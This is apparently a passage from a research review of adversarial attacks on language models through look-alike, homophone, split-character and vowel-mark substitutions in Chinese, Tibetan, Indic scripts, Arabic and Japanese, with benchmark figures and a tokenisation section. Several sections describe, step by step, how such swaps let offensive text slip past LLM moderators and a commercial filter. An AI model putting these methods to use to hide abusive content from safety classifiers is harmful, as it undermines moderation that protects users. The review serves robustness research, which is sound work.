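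Attacks find characters with similar shapes in two ways. Huang and Chen drew about 20,000 characters as small images and compared the images, which finds pairs such as 日 ("day") and 曰 ("to say"). Liu and colleagues chose among characters that share a component, such as 没 ("not") and 投 ("throw"), which both have 殳 on the right. Characters that share a component may not look alike, because the component may be a small part of one and most of the other.

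Similarity between characters is less clearly defined in Chinese than in Korean, where a formula generates all 65 neighbours of a syllable. Two programs that swap "similar" Chinese characters may therefore use quite different lists.

### Chinese has no spaces between words

Attacks designed for English usually replace one word at a time and use spaces to find the words, but Chinese text has no spaces between words. The phrase 研究生命, "to study life", consists of 研究 ("to study") and 生命 ("life"), but its first three characters also spell 研究生, "postgraduate student". An attack that replaced 研究生 as a word would cut 生命 in half. Liu and colleagues therefore use the program Jieba to divide the text into words before altering it.

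In *Generating Adversarial Examples in Chinese Texts Using Sentence-Pieces*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2020) built a vocabulary of 60,000 "pieces" without first dividing the text into words, and trained a language model to suggest replacements for them. Nine per cent of the pieces are single characters. Most are words of two or three characters, and some are whole phrases. A replacement can be shorter or longer than the original, so 今天 ("today") can become 今日 (a synonym), 今天的 ("today's") or just 今.

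The attacks targeted Chinese BERT classifiers on four tasks, with 200 texts for each. On posts from the social network Weibo, replacing pieces reduced accuracy from 92.0 to 35.0 per cent, and replacing single characters reduced it to 27.0 per cent. Human judges rated the piece-based versions 4.2 out of 5 for fluency and the character-based versions 4.0. On the other three tasks, replacing pieces also succeeded slightly less often than replacing characters and produced slightly better Chinese.

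An attack can change a text's meaning while keeping it fluent. In one court report, the attack changed 打伤 ("injured") to 重伤 ("seriously injured"), just before a forensic finding that the injuries were minor. The classifier's prediction then changed from intentional injury to drunk driving. The new prediction is wrong, but the altered report also contradicts itself.

### A search, step by step

Liu and colleagues used a greedy search, which changes the most important words first, to attack a Chinese BERT model that sorts shopping reviews. The model labelled the review 不好,有味非常刺鼻,而且还慢! ("Not good, the smell is very pungent, and it's slow too!") negative with 99 per cent confidence. Liu and colleagues give only the start and end of the search, so the probabilities in between are invented.

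1. The program divides the review into words, for example 不, 好, 有味, 非常, 刺鼻, 而且, 还 and 慢.
2. It ranks the words by how far the model's confidence falls without each one. Suppose confidence falls to 60 per cent without 不 ("not"), to 80 per cent without 刺鼻 ("pungent"), and hardly at all without the others.
3. It starts with 不 (*bù*) and lists homophones such as 部 ("department"), 步 ("step") and 布 ("cloth"). It discards any that break the rules on how much the text may change.
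4. It tries the remaining candidates and keeps the most damaging one. Suppose 部 lowers confidence to 55 per cent. The label is still "negative", so the search continues.
5. It moves on to 刺鼻 and finds 词鼻, literally "word nose". The model now labels the review positive, with 89 per cent confidence, and the search stops.

If the label never changes, the program gives up once it has run out of words it may alter.

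With five candidates for each of the eight words, there would be 6⁸ − 1 = 1,679,615 possible altered reviews. The greedy search needs at most 8 queries to rank the words and 40 to test the candidates.

However, there is no limit on the number of altered words. The homophone attack changed 38 per cent of the words on average, even though the new text had to be similar to the old. Huang and Chen alter only the most important third of the words and penalise long chains of association. Their score for an altered text is (1 − *C*) ÷ *L*, where *C* is the victim's confidence in the correct label and *L* is the total number of steps between the original words and their replacements. A text that lowers confidence to 0.4 in two steps scores higher (0.3) than one that lowers it to 0.2 in four steps (0.2).

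### Success against readability

Liu and colleagues tested four kinds of replacement separately and then together. They attacked 500 shopping reviews and 500 news texts, and a second model sorted the news texts by topic. Four volunteers rated 30 altered texts from each attack from 1 to 5 for consistency (how well the original label still fits) and fluency (how coherent the sentence is). All the figures in the table are for attacks that applied the similarity rule.

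| Replacement | Reviews: success | Consistency | Fluency | News: success | Consistency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms from a dictionary | 56.5% | 2.94 | 2.69 | 75.0% | 3.10 | 3.07 |
| Words suggested by a language model | 48.0% | 3.41 | 3.70 | 75.8% | 3.20 | 3.90 |
| Homophones | 49.6% | 4.44 | 4.31 | 86.2% | 4.43 | 3.57 |
| Similar shapes | 31.0% | 3.75 | 3.31 | 59.8% | 3.90 | 3.73 |
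| All four | 87.5% | 3.13 | 2.94 | 98.0% | 2.97 | 3.43 |

The combined attack succeeds most often because it can try four changes to each word, but the texts it produces are among the worst. A consistency score of about 3 means that volunteers were often unsure whether the original label still applied. The 87.5 per cent therefore can't be read as the share of reviews that people understand but the model misclassifies.

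Homophones performed best in this comparison. On reviews, their success rate was 7 points lower than that of dictionary synonyms, but their consistency score was 1.5 points higher. On news, they had the highest success rate of any single method and also the highest consistency, so a more successful attack isn't always less readable.

The similarity rule is a doubtful substitute for human readers. It reduced the success rate of homophone swaps on reviews from 74.1 to 49.6 per cent but made no difference on news. The rule uses another language model to compare the original and altered texts, and that model may well process 部 as "department", as the attacked model does. The rule could then reject altered reviews that a Chinese reader would understand at once.

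Huang and Chen's results fit the idea of a trade-off better. They asked three people to restore sentences altered by their attack and two older ones, then measured how far the restored text was from the original, with 0 meaning no difference. Their attack reduced a BERT model's accuracy on takeaway reviews the most, from 93.4 to 32.8 per cent. It was also the hardest to undo, with an average distance of 0.18. The easiest to undo, one of the older attacks, had a distance of 0.08 and reduced accuracy to 52.8 per cent.

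### Do the swaps fool large language models?

Huang and Chen also gave their altered texts to two chatbots, Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen. On takeaway reviews, ERNIE Bot's accuracy fell from 89.2 to 57.7 per cent and Tongyi Qianwen's from 84.7 to 66.5. On offensive texts, their accuracy fell by only 7 and 10 points. Huang and Chen suggest that these texts contain so much offensive language that a few swaps don't hide it. They had found the swaps by testing them on smaller models, so attacking the chatbots directly might have lowered accuracy further. When they attacked Baidu's commercial text filter directly, the share of offensive texts it caught fell from 96.4 to 25.2 per cent.

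*ToxiCloakCN* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test of disguised insults. It used 4,582 sentences, half of them offensive. One version replaced 30 per cent of the characters in each sentence with homophones, and another used emoji. With a Chinese prompt, GPT-4o's macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for offensive and inoffensive sentences) fell from 0.796 to 0.727 on homophones and to 0.754 on emoji. The score for a simple list of forbidden words fell from 0.300 to 0.003 on homophones.

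Xiao and colleagues also tried adding the pinyin of each sentence to the prompt, since homophones have the same pinyin as the words they replace. They conclude that this made every model worse, but their figures for GPT-4o contradict that conclusion. Its scores fell only on unaltered text. On the homophone sentences, its score rose from 0.727 to 0.741 with the Chinese prompt and from 0.709 to 0.719 with the English one.

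Guo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Pronunciation*, objected that such machine-made swaps are too predictable. They collected 500 real posts from the Chinese platform RedNote, each with at least one word replaced by something that sounds similar. Half are offensive, and the rest are mostly jokes and typing errors. OpenAI's o3-mini had the best F1, 0.672, barely above the 0.667 from flagging every post. However, 88 per cent of the posts it flagged were offensive, compared with 50 per cent when every post is flagged, though it missed 46 per cent of the offensive ones. Pinyin helped here too, raising GPT-4o's F1 from 0.597 to 0.651.

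The posts have no undisguised versions, so we can't tell how many the models would have missed anyway. Yang and colleagues' CNTP benchmark allows that comparison. They took 2,533 toxic sentences and disguised the toxic part in eight ways, changing just under 30 per cent of the characters on average. Native speakers rated readability from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded sentences rated below 3. The table shows the average share of toxic sentences that nine language models detected when prompted in Chinese, calculated from their figures for each model.

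| Disguise | Readability | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | not rated | 86% |
| Traditional forms | 4.5 | 90% |
| Full pinyin | 4.4 | 79% |
| Characters in a different order | 3.8 | 77% |
| Emoji | 3.9 | 74% |
| Splitting | 3.5 | 69% |
| Similar shapes | 3.7 | 69% |
| Pinyin initials | 3.5 | 57% |
| Homophones | 4.2 | 51% |

People found homophones easy to read, and models missed about half of them. The models missed pinyin initials nearly as often, but readers had more trouble with those.

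GPT-4o detected 21 per cent of the homophone sentences when its instructions were in English and 49 per cent when they were in Chinese. Its detection rate for undisguised sentences was almost the same, at 77 per cent with English instructions and 81 per cent with Chinese ones.

A high detection rate doesn't prove that a model can interpret the disguised text. After Yang and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on ten disguised examples, its detection rate for split characters rose from 59 to 98 per cent, but the share of harmless sentences it flagged also rose, from 3 to 31 per cent. Most of the model's explanations that they checked were wrong. It had apparently learned to treat odd spelling as toxic.

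### What do the tests from 2026 add?

*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It used only shape-based disguises, either splitting characters or replacing them with look-alike symbols from other scripts. As a check on readability, two people tried to identify 572 altered characters without context and got 99 per cent right.

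The researchers marked the words that decide whether each text is harmful. They then altered only those words, only the rest of the text, or both, and compared models' answers on each version with those on the original, giving 176,916 pairs of answers. After the changes, the share of harmful texts that models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of other texts they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7 points. Models still answered correctly in 75.7 per cent of the cases they had got right before.

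The models kept 77.3 per cent of their correct answers when the attack altered only the decisive words, 81.6 per cent when it altered only the other words, and 68.3 per cent when it altered both. The gap between the first two figures is surprisingly small, given that altering the other words left every decisive word intact.

These percentages make the damage look greater than it was overall. On the 157 most carefully balanced texts, models labelled 65.1 per cent correctly before splitting and 60.0 per cent after. They kept 83.6 per cent of their original correct answers, or about 54 of the 65 points, and gained about 6 points from texts they had previously got wrong. Many of the cases may be borderline, since the annotators often disagreed about the labels at first, with an agreement score of 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

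Look-alike symbols did more damage than splitting when the models received text, but slightly less when they received a picture of it. When warned that the text might contain disguised characters, the models kept only 1 to 2 percentage points more of their correct answers.

Wang and colleagues did not include homophones, which had caused the most trouble in the earlier benchmark. *Phun-Bench* tests them, but in word puzzles and on models from 2024 and 2025. Yue and colleagues replaced the characters of 1,098 four-character idioms with homophones. For example, 人杰地灵 (*rénjié dìlíng*), roughly "a fine place that produces fine people", became the meaningless 仁截帝聆. Three Chinese students solved nearly all of a sample, while the models did much worse.

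The models had the necessary facts about pronunciation. When Yue and colleagues asked for the pinyin of 5,345 single characters, the models generally beat the students. In another task, which used sentences containing a pun, every model found the punning word more than 90 per cent of the time but named the word it stood for much less often. The models evidently detected that something was odd about the sentence but often could not get from the sound to the intended word. No published test appears to have measured how well the leading models of 2026 handle homophones in abusive posts.

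### Does the wrong meaning do more harm than fragmentation?

When an attack swaps a Chinese character for one that looks or sounds similar, the replacement is usually another common character with its own token and meaning, so the model receives a misleading word. In Korean, by contrast, a changed syllable is often rare, and the tokeniser may break it into bytes.

Liu and colleagues found that this can be enough to fool a model. Chinese BERT normally gives every character its own token, so swapping 不 for 部 changes one token without changing the number of tokens. Without the similarity rule, homophone swaps still overturned 74.1 per cent of the model's correct answers. Some replacements may have been missing from its vocabulary, but that can't explain swaps between everyday characters. In one news text, about keeping the spirit of the New Year, the attack replaced the first character of the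 word for "should" (应, *yīng*) with 赢 (*yíng*), "to win". This removed a clue and added a false one, and the model changed its label for the text from culture to sport.

Newer models have tokens for whole Chinese words, so a swap can also break up a word such as 应该 ("should"). Yang and colleagues' results suggest that this matters less than the change in meaning. Traditional forms, which usually change the tokens but keep the meaning, did not hurt the models' performance. Full pinyin spells out each character's sound in Latin letters without suggesting another word. Models detected 79 per cent of the sentences with full pinyin but only 51 per cent of those with homophones, although readers found the two about equally easy.

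Guo and colleagues found a similar difference in real posts. Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 of 0.574 when people used other Chinese characters and 0.891 when they used Latin letters. One of the posts reads as "This building is sheltered from the wind", but when spoken aloud it means that some idiot has gone crazy. GPT-4o reasoned step by step and concluded that the post was an ordinary description of a building.

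None of these studies tests the explanation directly. Latin letters are conspicuous in a Chinese sentence and may signal to a model that the text is disguised, and Guo and colleagues' posts differ in much more than the type of disguise. A proper test would replace the same characters with two sets of homophones, common ones that have their own tokens and rare ones that the tokeniser splits into bytes. It would first check that people can read both sets equally well.

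## Do the same methods work on Tibetan, Indic scripts, Arabic and Japanese?

The greedy search that works on Chinese text needs a script with replaceable units and a list of plausible replacements for them. Researchers have drawn up such lists for Tibetan and for nine Indic scripts, and their attacks changed many of the classifiers' correct answers to wrong ones. In Arabic, adding vowel marks that writers normally leave out was enough to make some models fail. The Japanese evidence comes from random typing errors rather than a search. For all of these scripts, there is less evidence that people can still read the altered text.

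### How a Tibetan syllable fits together

Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Roof of the World*, a survey of Tibetan language technology, describe a script of 30 consonants and 4 vowel signs that combine under strict spelling rules. Each syllable has a root consonant. Other consonants can stand before, above, below and after it, and a small mark, the *tsheg*, separates the syllable from the next. The syllable བསྒྲུབས་ (*bsgrubs*, "accomplished") fills almost every position:

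| Position | Letter | Code point |
|---|---|---|
| Before the root | བ (b) | U+0F56 |
| Above the root | ས (s) | U+0F66 |
| Root | ག (g) | U+0F92 |
| Below the root | ར (r) | U+0FB2 |
| Vowel sign | ུ (u) | U+0F74 |
| After the root | བ (b) | U+0F56 |
| Last letter | ས (s) | U+0F66 |
| Separator | ་ | U+0F0B |

On its own, ག is U+0F42. It has a different code here because it hangs below another letter.

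Tibetan does not mark where words end, so an attack on whole words would first need a program to find them, as in Chinese. An attack on single letters would often break the spelling rules. Syllables are easy to find because a mark called the tsheg separates them, and replacements taken from a list of existing syllables are at least correctly formed.

The same Tibetan text can also be encoded in several ways, as in Korean. According to the survey, Chinese national standards give each of 7,198 whole stacks its own code, while Unicode builds stacks from parts, which files may store in different orders.

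### TSAttacker: syllables from similar contexts

Cao, Dawa and colleagues (2023), in *Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!*, built an attack called TSAttacker. It draws on 7,652 syllables, each with a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the contexts in which the syllable occurs. One syllable may replace another if the angle between their vectors is at most 45 degrees. The attack then works as follows:

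1. It replaces each syllable in turn with an "unknown" placeholder and records the fall in the probability of the model's label, S.
2. It tries every candidate for each syllable and keeps the one that lowers the probability most. This largest fall is ΔP*.
3. It gives each syllable the score softmax(S) × ΔP*. The softmax function turns the values of S into positive weights that add up to 1.
4. It makes the replacements in order of score until the label changes.

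Suppose a text has two syllables, with S = 0.5 for the first and 0.2 for the second. The weights are 0.57 and 0.43. If the best replacements lower the probability by 0.1 and 0.3, the scores are 0.06 and 0.13, so TSAttacker changes the second syllable first. A search that ranked syllables only by importance would start with the first.

The attacks targeted two sizes of CINO, a multilingual model for minority languages of China. Cao and colleagues trained both to sort news titles and full articles into twelve topics and to label sentences as positive or negative.

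| Task | CINO version | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Labels changed | Syllables changed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titles | base | 67.3% | 30.9% | 76.1% | 1.6 |
| Titles | large | 68.5% | 34.2% | 74.9% | 1.7 |
| Articles | base | 75.8% | 37.2% | 71.2% | 39.2 |
| Articles | large | 75.0% | 42.2% | 67.0% | 42.0 |
| Sentiment | base | 74.3% | 51.9% | 63.8% | 2.9 |
| Sentiment | large | 77.6% | 51.0% | 65.7% | 2.7 |

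Titles average 16 syllables, sentiment sentences 28 and articles 689, so the attack changed about 10 per cent of the syllables in the short texts and 6 per cent in the articles.

Cao and colleagues call the share of changed labels the attack success rate, but they don't seem to use the usual definition, which counts only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. If the attack had overturned 63.8 per cent of the base model's correct sentiment labels, accuracy would have fallen by 47 points, but it fell by 22. The figures make sense if the rate also includes texts that the model had misjudged before the attack, because with only two labels, changing a wrong one corrects it. In that case, about 43 in every 100 texts went from right to wrong and 21 from wrong to right, so the attack overturned 58 per cent of the correct answers.

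The number of altered syllables is a poor measure of whether a text kept its meaning, because syllables from similar contexts can have quite different meanings, as "rise" and "fall" do in English. When Cao and colleagues allowed angles of up to 60 degrees, the attack succeeded more often and the replacements were less similar to the originals, but the number of altered syllables did not clearly change. They did not report ratings by readers.

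### TSCheater: syllables that look alike

The same team's later attack, *TSCheater* (2024), replaces syllables with similar-looking ones from a database, using a greedy search to decide which to replace first. The team compared it with existing methods on eight victim models, using five measures that included visual similarity and acceptance by human readers.

TSCheater relies on the idea that syllables that look alike have similar meanings. This is true of many forms of the same verb. Removing the last letter of བསྒྲུབས, for example, gives its future form, བསྒྲུབ. But བར (*bar*, "interval") and པར (*par*, "photograph") look almost the same and have different meanings. Their first letters differ only in whether the top is closed.

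In *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts*, Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024) added human checks. They attacked classifiers based on Tibetan-BERT, a model trained only on Tibetan. They used TSAttacker, TSCheater and a third attack, TSTricker, in which language models suggest replacement syllables or words. They discarded every altered text whose edit distance from the original was more than a tenth of its length. Three annotators then compared each remaining text with its original and rated it from 1 to 5. Only texts that all three rated 4 or 5 went into the benchmark, AdvTS.

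This filtering matters because automatic attacks produce many unusable texts. About 90 per cent of the altered texts generated for AdvGLUE, an English benchmark, either changed the original meaning or divided the annotators. Cao and colleagues report a similar problem in Tibetan, so when an attack has a high success rate before human checking, most of its successes may be texts that readers would reject.

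A rating of 5 doesn't guarantee that the meaning survives, because annotators can give it when they see no change in a text's appearance or when they find no change in its meaning. Swapping བར for པར might change the meaning without annotators seeing any difference.

On AdvTS, the small, base and large versions of CINO averaged 56.1, 55.7 and 57.3 per cent accuracy. In the TSAttacker experiments, the base and large versions averaged about 71 and 73 per cent on unaltered texts from the same two datasets. The difference of roughly 15 points suggests that some changes chosen to fool Tibetan-BERT also fool CINO. A firmer comparison would use the unaltered versions of the AdvTS texts, since those texts may be easier or harder to classify than average.

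Nobody outside the team seems to have repeated this work. The survey by Cao and colleagues covers 140 English-language papers up to September 2026, and all the adversarial studies it lists come from this team.

### Does the look-alike method carry over to Devanagari?

*TSCheater* presents its method as suitable for other scripts with attached vowel signs and illustrates this with Hindi and Bengali. It reports no experiments on either language, and nobody appears to have tested the method on them since.

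A separate study did test the underlying idea. Ghosh, Dabre and Bhattacharyya (2024), in *Are Language Models Agnostic to Linguistically Grounded Perturbations?*, attacked models in twelve Indian languages written in nine scripts. Their attack replaces single characters, not whole syllables, and takes look-alikes from lists that an expert compiled by hand. It ranks words by importance and changes at most one character in each. These are some of the changes it can make:

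| Change | Language | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-looking letter | Hindi | बेकार (*bekār*, "useless") | वेकार |
| Digit that looks like a letter | Gujarati | ગરમ (*garam*, "hot") | ગ૨મ, with the digit 2 |
| Consonant with a similar sound | Bengali | কখনো (*kakhano*, "ever") | খখনো |
| Long vowel for a short one | Bengali | করেনি (*kareni*, "did not do") | করেনী |
| Joined consonants in reverse order | Hindi | शब्द (*shabd*, "word") | शद्ब |

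In the last row, Devanagari joins two consonants into one conjunct, which readers see as a unit but the file stores as separate parts. Ghosh and colleagues did not measure the effect of this change separately from that of look-alike letters.

Their sentiment test used four small models. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the languages. For comparison, the last column gives the result of an attack that could replace any consonant with any other consonant and any vowel with any other vowel.

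| Model | Unaltered | Similar appearance | Similar sound | Any letter of the same type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndicBERT v2 | 93.7 | 46.2 | 27.6 | 19.4 |
| MuRIL | 85.5 | 23.4 | 18.9 | 10.1 |
| XLM-R | 81.4 | 37.3 | 23.7 | 17.6 |
| Multilingual BERT | 63.6 | 20.8 | 15.0 | 8.2 |

The attacks changed between 7 and 18 per cent of the words. Ghosh and colleagues call the last attack random, but it also searches for the most damaging replacement, using a larger pool of candidates. Against IndicBERT it used an average of 44 queries per text, compared with 29 for look-alikes. As they point out, a larger pool gives an attack more chances to succeed. Unrelated letters may therefore be no more confusing to a model than similar ones. Testing this would require running both attacks with the same number of candidates.

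The pool of substitute letters also depends on the script. In most languages, swapping consonants did more damage than swapping vowels, but not in Tamil. Tamil has relatively few consonant letters (it uses the same one for *k* and *g*, for example), so an attack has fewer similar-sounding consonants to choose from.

Three native speakers of each language judged altered Hindi and Bengali sentences. With look-alike letters, the share they labelled correctly fell from 98 to 86 per cent in Hindi and from 94 to 80 per cent in Bengali. With unrestricted letters, it fell from 94 to 86 per cent in Hindi and from 98 to 68 per cent in Bengali. The changes therefore obscured some of the meaning for people too, though their accuracy fell far less than the models' did. For sound-based changes, the judges listened to recordings, so their good results (90 per cent in Hindi and 82 per cent in Bengali) don't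 show that the altered spellings are easy to read.

Ghosh and colleagues did not test Hindi or Bengali in Latin letters, a common way of writing them in chat. *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026), a project on detecting machine-written Hindi, mixes Devanagari and Latin letters. One of its examples replaces the र of भारत ("India") with a Latin *r*. The paper describes the two letters as visually similar, but they are more alike in sound than in shape, and the Latin letter breaks the line along the top of the word. This makes the substitution much easier to notice than the one with the Gujarati digit.

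### Dots and vowel marks in Arabic

Many Arabic letters differ only in their dots. Adding one dot to the first letter of حبر (*ḥibr*, "ink") gives خبر (*khabar*, "news"). Short vowels are optional marks above or below the letters, and everyday text usually omits them. Without them, كتب can be read as *kataba* ("he wrote") or *kutub* ("books").

Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, used both features to attack five models that label tweets as positive or negative. A third attack respelled words to suggest another dialect, for example by writing هو ("he") as هوا. All three were black-box attacks, with a separate set of altered tweets for each model. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

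| Model | Unaltered | Vowel marks added | Similar-looking letters | Dialect spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94 | 2 | 0 | 91 |
| CaMeLBERT | 95 | 15 | 17 | 64 |
| Multilingual BERT | 87 | 45 | 48 | 65 |
| XLM-T | 94 | 65 | 73 | 80 |
| MARBERT | 99 | 94 | 86 | 97 |

AraBERT's 2 per cent accuracy is far worse than guessing between two labels. If the labels were balanced, edits that only hid the meaning would leave a model near 50 per cent, so the attack must have steered it towards wrong answers.

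The tweets used to train the classifiers contained no vowel marks, which helps explain why adding them did so much harm. A program could undo this attack by deleting all vowel marks before classification, though this would also remove the distinctions they make in the few texts that use them. It could not undo a dot swap, because the result is another ordinary letter. MARBERT's original training text included many tweets in dialect and mixed scripts, and Alajmi and colleagues think this made it more robust.

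They used software rather than readers to judge whether the altered tweets kept their meaning, and the measures gave conflicting results. For AraBERT's tweets with added vowel marks, one measure gave a similarity of 84 per cent and another gave 26 per cent. Correct vowel marks should not trouble readers, but marks that turn "books" into "he wrote" could mislead them too.

In *Supporting Undotted Arabic with Pre-trained Language Models*, Rom and Bar (2021) remove the dots from some letters without adding others, and they present the result as still understandable to people. This is a milder change than using the wrong dots, because it leaves the letter ambiguous rather than pointing to a different word.

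Arabic letters also change shape according to their position in a word. Unicode normally uses one code for all the shapes of a letter, but it keeps separate codes for individual shapes for older systems. Text that uses the separate codes can look normal but produce different tokens. NFKC normalisation converts these codes back to ordinary letters. Alajmi and colleagues did not test this kind of change.

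### One wrong key in Japanese

Japanese mixes Chinese characters, or *kanji*, with two syllabaries, hiragana and katakana. People often type the sounds in Latin letters, and input software converts them. Typing *sanka* can produce 参加 ("participation") or its homophone 酸化 ("oxidation"). A typing error can change the whole conversion.

Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, imitated five kinds of error in 384 multiple-choice questions. They altered about 10 per cent of the eligible characters or words, chosen at random, and left the answer choices intact. The table shows the average accuracy of eleven models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters:

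| Error | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 参加 | 60.9% |
| Two letters swapped | 参加 (*sanka*) → 三亜k (*sanak*) | 56.2% |
| One wrong letter | 単語 (*tango*, "word") → 派n後 (*hango*) | 54.2% |
| Wrong word with the same sound | 参加 → 酸化 | 60.5% |
| English word typed in Japanese mode | minecraft → みねｃらｆｔ | 60.9% |
| Wide Latin letters | AI → ＡＩ | 61.0% |

The first two errors do more damage to the text than one wrong key does in Korean, where the mistake usually stays within a syllable block. They may also be easier to notice than the mistakes people leave in their messages, since a user who sees 派n後 will probably retype it. The program picks the two letters to swap at random, so they may not be adjacent.

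The tiny loss from homophones is surprising, because in an earlier test Chinese homophones kept models from detecting about half of the toxic sentences. That test disguised the toxic part of each sentence, while Mibayashi and Ohshima replaced words chosen at random from a predefined list. A question with none of the listed words stayed unchanged. On the 128 questions about everyday knowledge, no model's score changed by more than one question, which suggests that few of them contained a damaging swap. The results therefore don't show that Japanese models can cope with homophones in important words. The last two errors have a similar limit, since they can only be applied to questions that contain Latin letters or digits.

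None of the five errors replaces a character with its equivalent in the other syllabary, such as か (*ka*) with カ, although this would change the character and keep the sound. Mibayashi and Ohshima note that researchers have rarely tested whether attacks designed for alphabets work on languages with several writing systems, such as Japanese.

### Which features recur?

Several features create the same opportunity in more than one script:

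| Feature | Where it occurs | What an attack can do |
|---|---|---|
| Characters that differ by a small stroke or dot | All the scripts discussed here | Swap look-alikes |
| Different spellings with the same or a similar sound | Korean, Chinese, Indic scripts, Japanese | Swap characters and keep the word recognisable aloud |
| Parts of a syllable stored separately | Tibetan, Indic scripts | Change a vowel sign or one consonant in a stack |
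| Several encodings of similar-looking text | Korean, Tibetan, Arabic, wide letters in Japanese | Change the tokens with little or no change on the screen |
| No spaces between words | Chinese, Tibetan, Japanese | Replace characters or syllables without first finding the words |

The list of replacements is harder to transfer to other scripts than the search. Korean has a formula for generating replacements, but for other scripts someone has to compile a list or compare character shapes, and the attack's success depends partly on how long that list is.

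Other features are specific to one script. Tibetan marks syllable boundaries but not word boundaries, which makes syllables unusually easy to target. Arabic writers can add vowel marks without misspelling anything. Japanese writers choose between kanji and two syllabaries within a sentence, so they can often write the same word correctly in several ways, each with different tokens.

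## How much of the damage comes from tokenisation, and does it differ between scripts?

Changing 감기 to 검기 puts a wrong word into the sentence and also replaces a familiar token with less familiar pieces. If a model's accuracy then falls, either change could be responsible. A better tokeniser can undo only the harm from the second change, so it matters how much harm each one does.

Researchers can separate the effect of tokenisation from the effect of the altered text itself in two ways. They can keep the text unchanged and move only the token boundaries, or they can give the same altered text to models that differ only in their tokenisers.

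### Changing the tokens but not the text

The canonical tokenisation is one of many sequences that spell the same text. Ghosh and Jyothi define the whole set for a text *x* and a vocabulary *V*:

T(*x*) = {*t* ∈ *V*\* : decode(*t*) = *x*}

Here *V*\* is the set of all possible token sequences, and decode joins a sequence back into text. Suppose a vocabulary contains 감기, 기가 ("giga"), 감, 기 and 가. Leaving single bytes aside, 감기가 then has three valid segmentations:

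- 감기 | 가, the canonical one
- 감 | 기가, which has the same number of tokens but a different boundary
- 감 | 기 | 가, the character-level one

A model that depended only on the text would give the same answer for all three, so any difference between the answers must come from the tokens.

A misspelling can produce a rare Korean syllable that the tokeniser splits into bytes. Tests on re-segmented text miss this, because character-level segmentation keeps a syllable such as 감 whole if it has its own token. Their results may therefore understate the effect of broken tokens in Korean.

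### How well models cope in English

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tried this on 20 benchmarks, nearly all in English. They used three instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training in answering requests. For each text, they picked a random segmentation from all those that split the canonical tokens further, and they also tried splitting everything into characters. The models had no training on such input. The table shows how much of their original performance they kept, averaged over the benchmarks:

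| Model | Random segmentation | Character-level segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Qwen's results are remarkably good, but these percentages overstate how well the weaker models did because 11 of the benchmarks are multiple-choice. On one set of science questions, most with four options, OLMo's accuracy fell from 77.0 to 32.4 per cent when the text was split into single characters. It kept 42 per cent of its score but only 14 per cent of its margin over guessing.

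The canonical tokenisation isn't always the best. Llama's tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849 | 207 | 991 | 3. Grouping from the right gives 8 | 492 | 079 | 913, which lines up with thousands and millions. This change alone raised Llama's accuracy on ten-digit sums from 36.5 to 70.2 per cent.

Zheng and colleagues traced the models' tolerance to instruction tuning. Models without it produced gibberish when continuing text in single-character tokens, though some of the gibberish was relevant to the question. The first stage of instruction tuning largely fixed this. To find out why, they tuned a small Llama model in several ways. Tuning worked with a plain "Question" and "Answer" format but failed when nothing marked where the request ended and the reply began.

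They suggest that models understand re-segmented words but treat them as misspelt. A model without instruction tuning continues in the same style, producing more apparent misspellings, while a tuned model has learned to reply fluently however the request looks.

Two further tests support this. In the first, Llama 3.1 8B had to repeat a word and correct any typing errors. It succeeded on 90.8 per cent of re-segmented words before instruction tuning and 92.0 per cent after. In the second, it saw a correctly spelt word split into single characters next to a real misspelling in normal tokens, such as "farmer" and "farme", and had to pick the misspelt one. It was right 48.2 per cent of the time before tuning and 55.8 per cent after, when guessing would give 50.

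If the explanation is right, a model may use much the same skill to handle odd segmentations and real typing errors. It could then be worse at both in languages where it has seen fewer misspellings, though Zheng and colleagues did not test this.

### The same test in 27 languages

Ghosh and Jyothi extended the test to 27 languages, six tasks and three instruction-tuned models. They re-segmented the whole question, including the instructions and answer choices, and averaged the results of five random segmentations. The table shows the average share of each model's score that it lost:

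| Model | Random segmentation | Character-level segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Both studies tested the same Llama model, and four of the tasks have close English counterparts. Comparing them gives a rough idea of how much worse the problem is outside English. These are Llama's losses as a share of its score, with the English ones calculated from Zheng and colleagues' figures:

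| Task | English, random | 27 languages, random | English, characters | 27 languages, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 14.3% | 27.5% | 19.5% | 48.7% |
| Science questions (ARC) | 18.5% | 24.3% | 29.4% | 41.2% |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 20.7% | 25.8% | 34.1% | 43.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 17.0% | 20.4% | 35.2% | 35.0% |

Losses in mathematics are about twice as large across the languages as in English, while losses in general knowledge differ little. The two studies selected different questions and drew random segmentations in slightly different ways, so small gaps in the table mean little. Even so, Llama's tolerance is clearly limited in English too, and the other languages do not account for all of Ghosh and Jyothi's larger average losses.

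The studies also differ on which tasks lose the most performance. In English, models kept more of their performance when they wrote a short answer than when they chose from a list. In Ghosh and Jyothi's results, performance fell more on the written-answer tasks, perhaps partly because models can still get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing.

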